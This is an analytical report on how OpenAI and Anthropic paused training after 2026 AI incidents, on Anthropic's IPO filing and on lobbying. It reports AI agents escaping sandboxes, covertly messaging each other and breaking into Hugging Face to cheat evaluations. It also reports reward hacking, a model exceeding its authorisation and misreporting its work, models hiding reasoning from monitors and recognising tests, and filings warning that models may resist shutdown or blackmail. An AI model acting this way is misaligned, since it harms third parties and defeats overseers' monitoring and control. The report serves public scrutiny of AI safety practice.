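Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay of its Muse AI launch while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders cannot tell how much Meta gave up by delaying Muse, or how much Anthropic gave up by delaying its pretraining, without the companies' original schedules.

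### From the Hugging Face breach to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's problems began two months before the attack, while it was training research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work alone started leaving messages for one another in an internal service, and one of them gained access to the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but training continued.

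By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed some of the access the agents had gained and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The company says the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find ways to cheat on the evaluation.

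Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then responded in several stages.

1. OpenAI stopped the evaluations and deactivated the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI (2026) states that it also encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. In its research clusters, the company stopped frontier models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then examined each type of work before letting it resume.
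2. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. People often call this the August pause because OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but it followed the July incident and the company did not give exact dates.
3. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it would delay the release. Eleven days later a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.
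4. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments.
5. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days".

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued work on customer products, smaller training runs and other research during the pause. OpenAI therefore slowed the development of future models while it kept earning money from existing ones. It did not say when it had planned to release Astra or start its largest run, so outsiders can't calculate how much time it lost.

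Before the attack, OpenAI monitored its agents only in the work it considered riskiest, which did not include all of these training runs and evaluations. In October it tested its expanded monitoring on a simulation of the incident. The system would have warned staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The test somewhat overstates how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI's engineers already knew what behaviour to look for. It still suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the attack without OpenAI first solving alignment.

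### Anthropic's pauses

In February, months before the summer's incidents, Anthropic interrupted the training of a model called Mythos Preview after it found signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. The model had been writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and adding disclaimers to score better on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model, and changed the training environments that had led to this behavior.

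By spring the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. It also discovered that in some runs it had accidentally trained models on their written-out reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, ranging from reward hacking to tasks that did not work, and reinstated those only after repairing them.

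Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer of about 150 engineers alongside the pauses that followed the July incidents. The transfer can't have been a response to those incidents. Anthropic disclosed the transfer in August, but by its own account the engineers joined a security drive that began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

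On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. This happened during cybersecurity tests run by another organisation, which had left an internet connection open by mistake. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic paused cyber evaluations by outsiders, briefly paused its own, and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

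In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause. It did not disclose until 31 August that it had paused some training and testing after the incidents. Both statements can be true, since a company can keep training a model while shutting down some of the practice tasks. But anyone who heard only the first statement would have thought that Anthropic was carrying on as normal.

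Both companies partly blamed their training environments (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tried to escape from its test system, attacked other simulated systems and interfered with its own scoring. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour. However, Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws, and an ordinary training run contains a much smaller share of bad ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much such environments contributed to the real incidents.

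### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot during a training run that should have had no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, a staff member began reviewing it within three minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

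The September response was much faster than the one in July, when OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents were doing. But OpenAI's own rule sets a 30-minute limit for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. If the September alert was of this kind, staff stopped the run roughly two hours late.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. After July the company had kept a few outside connections for uses such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying its agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services involved. OpenAI's security work before it restarted its largest run in August had therefore missed weaknesses in most of these services.

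OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had repaired the weaknesses and cut frontier training off from the internet. It announced the restart on 23 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks anyone who relied on its announcements could have thought that training was still paused.

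During the pause, OpenAI still released models it had already finished. On 29 September, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before.

OpenAI's new safeguards may end up costing it more than the pause did. The pause lasted eleven days, about 3 per cent of a year, and OpenAI used a good deal of computing power during it to test its defences. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the inference (the computing needed to run a model) that it covers. If, hypothetically, that inference made up 15 per cent of the company's research computing, monitoring would add 3 per cent to the research computing bill every year. A company pausing mainly for publicity would have little reason to accept a permanent expense that few people notice, though OpenAI also has a strong commercial interest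 in not breaking into other companies again.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

While training was still on hold, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company built the model to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, with less supervision than earlier models needed.

In internal tests, the model was less prone than its predecessors to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a difficult task is complete. But it was more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version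 in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so the decision to withhold the model fits an existing policy. But the company did not publish a score that the model had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether it narrowly missed a fixed standard or whether OpenAI's leaders made a judgement about mixed results.

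OpenAI's account sounds more like a postponement than a cancellation, although news reports described the model as cancelled or scrapped. OpenAI planned to find out why it had become worse in these respects and to keep refining the underlying model, which may contribute to later versions of GPT-6. On 18 November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

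The decision hurt OpenAI's business to some extent, because customers pay for agents that finish difficult work and the company had to hold its annual developer conference the next day without its newest model. But the loss was smaller than it would have been a month earlier, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. Customers might also have disliked a model that acted without permission and misreported its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix these faults before release. This makes the decision weaker evidence of commitment than withholding a model that customers would have liked.

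Withholding a model also doesn't protect against what it does inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that the year's incidents had come largely from internal evaluations rather than customers' use, and that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it. David Sacks, by contrast, thinks AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. This episode gives some support to both views. OpenAI found a problem and acted on it without being legally required to, but nobody else could have forced it to act if its leaders had decided that the October launch mattered more.

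### What moved the companies

Between May and September, OpenAI became much more willing to stop training. In both months, its agents reached the internet from training environments that should have been isolated. In May, an internal team noticed, but training continued. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, although the agent had apparently done nothing worse than consult a chatbot.

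In the meantime, agents had attacked another company, OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical, AI company employees had published their letter on pacing, and both Altman and Amodei had called for pacing too. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring and written new rules about when to stop. All of this came before the September pause, so timing alone can't show how much each development contributed to it.

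OpenAI began stopping evaluations on 19 July, nine days before the employees published their letter and nearly three weeks before the finding about Astra, so neither can explain that first step. The finding can explain the extra restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra the same day, and this is the clearest case in which a written threshold affected what a company did. The two-week training pause is harder to explain, because it may have overlapped with the letter and OpenAI gives both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down.

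Public embarrassment may also have influenced OpenAI, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Once OpenAI found out, keeping the connection secret would have been difficult and probably foolish. A company would have had good reason to pause whether it cared only about its reputation or was frightened by what its agents had done.

Anthropic paused cyber evaluations and high-risk training environments, which were closely connected with the incidents but were not mentioned in the employees' letter. What it paused is more informative than when it did so. Anthropic also says it began looking for incidents of its own because of OpenAI's disclosure in July, which in this case had more effect than any warning about extinction.

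Employees may still have had influence that the dates don't show, because researchers who find a problem often argue for a pause before anything becomes public. There is little evidence about such arguments in July and August. Axios reported that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, and several other people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI, but their departures don't show whether they had wanted more caution or had been listened to.

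Amodei's essay of 12 September came too late to have caused any of the summer's pauses. The pauses probably influenced the essay instead, since Amodei used the attack on Hugging Face as one of his main arguments. The essay could have affected the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced that decision 16 days later, after Altman had endorsed pacing. Releasing a model more deceptive than its predecessor would then have been awkward, especially on the eve of the White House meeting where the companies signed their safety accord.

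OpenAI may also have had a more practical reason for its September pause if the October launch was already in difficulty. The pause covered evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and the company would normally need both to prepare a new agent for release. The test results are the only reason OpenAI has given, and they are enough to explain the decision, but the dates do not rule out the other explanations.

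Some pauses, such as Anthropic's freeze in April, happened without a public incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another, in which the company suspended limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after it had created new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Both companies could therefore act on internal warnings, at least when the people who saw a problem could get the attention of decision-makers, which they apparently could not at OpenAI in late May.

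### Decisions to proceed

The companies also released several powerful models in these months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it argued that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, gave a much more negative assessment based on the technical document released with the model. OpenAI reported there that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It was also unusually good at recognising when it was being tested, so it might have behaved well to pass.

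Later in September the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't disprove OpenAI's results, but it makes "better aligned" hard to accept as a general description. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions, but less than four weeks earlier it had released a model about which outsiders had similar worries.

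Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The company must have done nearly all of the work on the model before he published his essay, so the release is weak evidence of how it trained models afterwards. But Anthropic could have held the model back. Six days after the release, OpenAI gave up its October launch, so Anthropic had a new model on the market while its closest competitor was delaying one.

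None of this is inconsistent under Anthropic's definition of pacing. In August, the company wrote that pacing inside a company means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means a process that stops companies from competing by cutting safety, which requires verifiable cooperation with governments. Neither meaning requires a company to halt. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, made a similar distinction in August when she called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing meant giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they chose to or had to, and that no fixed delay was necessary.

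A company usually decides for itself how much time is enough. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take the time it needed, and thought market pressure would partly determine how long their efforts lasted. Anthropic's definition of pacing allows almost any release if the company believes its model is safe. That belief depends on its tests, and Anthropic admitted in its later analysis of the summer's incidents that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added tests for the behaviour in question, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

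The stronger defence of Anthropic is that Amodei had asked everyone to slow down and had never promised that his company would do so alone. Given the racing problem described earlier, this is a coherent reason for releasing Opus 5.5. It also means that Amodei's essay had not yet led his company to give up a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Progress on embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators. Outsiders have reported on work inside both companies, but their reports describe separate reviews and don't establish that either company has a permanent team of evaluators with employee-like access.

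METR carried out the October study at Anthropic described earlier, and Anthropic was also planning to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. This finding is a good example of what outside evaluators can contribute, since OpenAI was relying on that monitoring to decide when training was safe.

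OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected its products' safeguards. Both organisations said they had not verified the fixes. An embedded evaluator with continuing access could check them.

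## What stock market filings say about risk, spending and control

A company must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. The S-1 describes the company's business, finances, ownership and risks, and the company can't sell the shares until the registration takes effect, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026 and published its S-1 on 26 October. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, but Anthropic was the first listed company whose main business is developing frontier models.

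### Why the warnings carry legal weight

An executive who exaggerates or plays down a danger in an essay takes little legal risk. The risk is greater in an S-1 registration statement, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the document contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact readers need to avoid being misled. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

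The "risk factors" section of a filing lists what could make the shares lose value. It informs buyers and protects the company, because a shareholder who loses money after a disaster will find it hard to claim they weren't warned. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every serious danger they can think of, but little reason to say how likely each one is.

Before the filing, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, and that a document signed by its officers and directors would change this. The signatures do make false reassurance riskier. But leaving the warning out would have been riskier than including it, whatever Anthropic's leaders believed. The warning is poor evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety, because a company that cared nothing for safety would have received the same legal advice.

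The protection is also limited, because a company may mislead buyers if it describes something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems before the company filed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do.

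### What Anthropic told investors about its models

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it, or if it replicated or operated with a high degree of autonomy. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* also quotes a warning that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

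The blogger thezvi thought the S-1 downplayed the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. In September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade at more than 10 per cent. The S-1's warning about existential risk made the much weaker claim that a catastrophe was possible under certain conditions.

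Anthropic was more specific about misalignment. It told investors that models could "resist shutdown" and even use blackmail to preserve their operation or access, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It said they could also break into other organisations' systems against a user's intentions, and that the consequences could worsen as models gained autonomy.

Anthropic also warned that a serious accident involving another company's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. That risk gives the company a commercial reason to want rivals to be careful, so its support for common safety standards could come from self-interest as well as fear of catastrophe.

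Anthropic's September draft warned that models may be aware of its evaluations, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which may go unnoticed until after release. Reuters saw the draft, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The warning about evaluations is the most revealing admission because Anthropic relies on them to decide whether a model is safe to release. It therefore bears more directly on the company's decisions than a general statement about extinction.

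Anthropic's S-1 describes recursive self-improvement as a danger. The company said that its models already contribute to its research, and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Flaws in one model could pass to its successors and be difficult to find or repair. But by thezvi's reading, "closing the loop", in which AI does the work of improving AI, is also the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors would therefore have to accept the danger to get the expected profits.

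Anthropic also told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. If the harm exceeded both Anthropic's insurance and its assets, the victims or the government would have to bear the rest.

### The comparison with SpaceX

Many reports on the S-1 emphasised its length. Boston 25 News compared Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors with SpaceX's 38, and Hindustan Times gave similar figures for the September draft.

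| Document | Pages of risk factors | Pages in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | About 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, public S-1 | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX | 38 | 277 | 14% |

Page counts are weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its products are. Anthropic added 13 pages of risks between September and October, but the risk section's share of the document fell because other parts grew faster. The document's length also depends on what one counts. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* describes a 400-page document, which would reduce the share to 23 per cent. Lawyers differ in how often they repeat themselves, and thezvi complained that much of Anthropic's text appears several times. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when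 they go public.

It would be more useful to choose one danger, such as a model escaping from a test system, and compare what each company tells investors about past incidents, its safeguards and the limits of its tests.

In the long risk section of its September draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", described its returns as unclear, and said this work competed with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had published its 6 per cent computing figure earlier that month.

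### Revenue and the $80 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. In the third quarter alone it was about $17 billion, according to an amended filing in November.

The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares due in return become worth $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore arose because its own value had risen. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*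 wrongly attributed the loss largely to the cost of computing.

The operating loss, which leaves out these changes, was $693 million for the half-year. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Ali in *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*. It is therefore close to breaking even, and it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A company in that position has more freedom to delay a product than one that is running out of money.

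However, Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly. Most customers pay by usage and can switch to a competitor's new model if they prefer it, and five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. thezvi thinks customers did switch in the third quarter, when people disliked some of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and he expected Claude Opus 5.5 to restore growth. His explanation is a guess, since he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. But if he is right, one disappointing generation of models can slow Anthropic's growth, which gives its leaders a strong reason to release the next one soon.

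### Computing contracts and the cost of a delay

Anthropic has promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. Estimates of the total differ because they come from different documents and include different things.

| Source of the figure | Commitments | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, as described by The Wall Street Journal | About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years |
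| Public S-1, as added up by Kahawatungu | About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers |
| Public S-1, as read by thezvi | About $800 billion | Computing commitments |
| Amended filing | $895.4 billion | All committed spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure |

Part of the increase is probably real, because Anthropic signed or amended several agreements with SpaceX's AI business between May and October, and a September draft could not have included all of them. The last of these came after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. That is consistent with his definition of pacing, under which training continues, but Anthropic was making it more expensive to slow down while asking others to slow down too.

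At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn $895 billion. Business Today reports that about half of that amount is due after 2030. But more than $70 billion was due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. According to the Journal's account of the draft, quoted by thezvi, the company could not cancel most of its cloud deals and owed some of the money "regardless of actual usage".

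The SpaceX agreements show how such contracts affect a decision to delay. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, or $18.6 billion over six months. Suppose it has reserved all of this capacity for a new model that would bring in $4 billion a month (an invented figure), and then delays the model by six months because of a failed safety test. This example ignores other costs.

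| | Anthropic can stop paying for the chips | Anthropic must keep paying |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $24.0 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Payments saved | $18.6 billion | None |
| Cost of the delay | $5.4 billion | $24.0 billion |

The fixed contract makes the delay more than four times as expensive. Anthropic owes the $18.6 billion whether or not it delays, so delaying doesn't bring the saving that would otherwise have made up for most of the lost revenue.

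During a delay, Anthropic could still use some of the chips to serve customers with older models or run safety research. If half of the capacity did work worth what it cost, the delay would cost $14.7 billion. Such contracts add less to the cost of a delay when a company has plenty of other uses for its chips. A company that delayed a model despite these contracts would give stronger evidence of its intentions than one that could stop paying for its chips.

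### Who can choose safety over revenue

At most listed companies, shareholders who dislike a costly decision can replace the directors. Anthropic has largely removed this threat by dividing its shares into the five classes described on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and earlier investors | One vote per share | Yes |
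| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |

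The Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters however many shares Anthropic sells later. If the founders agreed among themselves, they could outvote all the other voting shareholders combined on those matters. Public shareholders also lack the board seats and vetoes that venture investors often negotiate.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls most of the company's board. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They don't decide whether to release a model, but they can replace directors who they think are neglecting the mission.

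Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This allows them to give up profit for safety but doesn't require it in any particular case. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws.

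### Whether the structure protects the mission

The case for Anthropic's structure is that its leaders can delay a model without losing their jobs. An investment fund that bought many shares could not take control and order the company to speed up. The trustees would not make money from allowing a dangerous release, because the trust's shares carry no right to profits.

The case against it is that the founders are equally protected from shareholders who want more caution. They also have a large combined stake, which The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts at about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They are therefore not disinterested in the way the trustees are meant to be, although they may care more about their mission than about another billion dollars each.

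The founders' power also weakens the trust. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* said the founders were giving up control of the board to outside experts whose financial benefit from Anthropic's success would be limited. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported a plan to give the founders extra votes, and thezvi found in the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust can therefore check the founders only if enough employees side with it or stay out of the dispute.

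Employees might side with the trust. According to thezvi, their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the most influential employees would be those who had pledged the most. They would still want those shares to be worth something, since a charity can do more with a larger gift. thezvi also doubts that the trustees would act as a safety body, and sees them as people suited to good corporate governance.

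The structure therefore protects strongly against impatient shareholders, but much less against founders who wrongly believe that a model is safe. Anthropic has admitted that models may recognise its tests, which makes such a mistake more plausible. A case in which the trust opposed the founders and won would be better evidence of its independence than its formal powers are.

### OpenAI's foundation and board

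OpenAI also separates control from ownership, but it gives control to a nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and gave the OpenAI Foundation about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Altman has no special shares comparable to the Anthropic founders' Class F, so the board can dismiss him, as an earlier board did in 2023.

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, they must consider only the company's mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require the company to halt a release. The S-1's summary of Anthropic's trust includes no comparable power, and the trust influences releases mainly by choosing directors.

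But the foundation is less independent than its position suggests. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of its directors also sat on OpenAI's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so a delay that lowered their value would leave it with less to spend on charity. Anthropic's trust does not have this financial stake in its company.

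Neither structure lets anyone force employees to stay. OpenAI's directors discovered this in 2023, and Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they removed a popular chief executive.

### Anthropic's first days on the stock market

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its original range of $70 to $78. When the offering closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers had bought 1.127 billion shares, for a total of $93.5 billion. Technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares.

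Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that demand for the offering was nearly seven times the number of shares available. This demand doesn't show that investors dismissed the warnings. thezvi points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. An investor who thought extinction fairly likely could still buy the shares, because every other investment would be worthless too. The price mostly reflects what investors expect if humanity survives.

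Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Axios published its article about worried employees the same day, but analysts gave other reasons for the fall, including a broader decline in technology shares and doubts about the cost of data centres. One analyst in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* warned that a slowdown in building data centres could slow Anthropic's development and so reduce its revenue and valuation. Shareholders who share this view would probably sell if the company announced a long pause.

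The fall also gave buyers a possible reason to sue. Under the 1933 Act, damages for a misleading S-1 can't be based on a price higher than the offer price. With the stock at $81.91, a buyer could claim $1.09 a share, whether they had paid the $83 offer price or $111.50. The maximum for all the shares in the offering would be about $1.2 billion, and buyers would first have to show that the S-1 was misleading.

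Listing on the stock market may make it easier for employees to object to the company's decisions. Employees other than the founders could sell up to about 316 million shares from the first trading day, according to Ali, and someone who has sold shares gives up less by resigning in protest. But employees who keep their shares can now see every day how news about safety affects their wealth.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to "business or political pressure". This sounds firmer than the S-1, in which, by thezvi's account, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but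 says that other pacing measures must be industry-wide. The two statements could be consistent if Anthropic will delay a model it thinks unsafe but won't otherwise slow down alone. Amodei gave shareholders no way to tell whether the company had waited long enough.

The company can afford a six-month delay. Its public offering raised nearly $92 billion before fees, on top of the $26 billion from technology companies and the cash it already had, so it could pay the $18.6 billion in the SpaceX example several times over. But it would still risk losing customers and growing more slowly, and the money it has raised only partly protects it from that.

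### OpenAI stays private for now

Altman said that OpenAI had postponed its own listing to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today. The company doesn't plan to list before 2027, and The Paypers reports that its president, Greg Brockman, believes it will be ready by then.

While OpenAI stays private, it has no publicly traded shares that could fall on the day it announces a pause. This fits Altman's argument in September that a private company can more easily act against its business interests. OpenAI may also have financial and legal reasons to wait. Technology shares fell in November, and Mint notes that OpenAI's losses had grown while Anthropic was making a small operating profit. Waiting also lets OpenAI put off describing its risks, contracts and internal incidents in a document that shareholders can sue over.

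OpenAI still needs investors in the meantime. In October it was hurrying to raise money before Anthropic's listing, in a deal that would reportedly value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion before the new investment. It told those investors that growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that annualised revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. A company that raises money on such a forecast will find it expensive to hold back a model, whether or not it is publicly traded.

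## Lobbying and campaign money compared with public warnings

Executives who warn about AI often also call for regulation, but a general call commits them to nothing. A bill sets out specific duties and penalties, so a company's position on a bill is better evidence of what regulation it would accept. For example, a company could back a bill that makes developers publish a safety plan, lobby against one that lets an official shut down a model, and still truthfully say that it supports regulation.

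Comparing bills requires knowing which developers they cover, what triggers a duty, who enforces it, how large the penalties are, and whether a federal bill would preempt, or replace, state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American bills with foreign laws and found recurring requirements, including a written safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. The largest developers already do much of this, so they give up little by supporting these requirements. A law that let the government stop a model could hurt them more, while they would benefit more from a federal law that removed stricter state rules.

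### Europe in 2023 and California in 2024

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then withdrew the remark. TIME reported in June that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk". The objection had some merit, since most uses of a chatbot are harmless, but it would have left the heaviest duties with businesses that use a model rather than the company that trains it. The extinction statement Altman had just signed concerned a broader danger than how businesses use chatbots.

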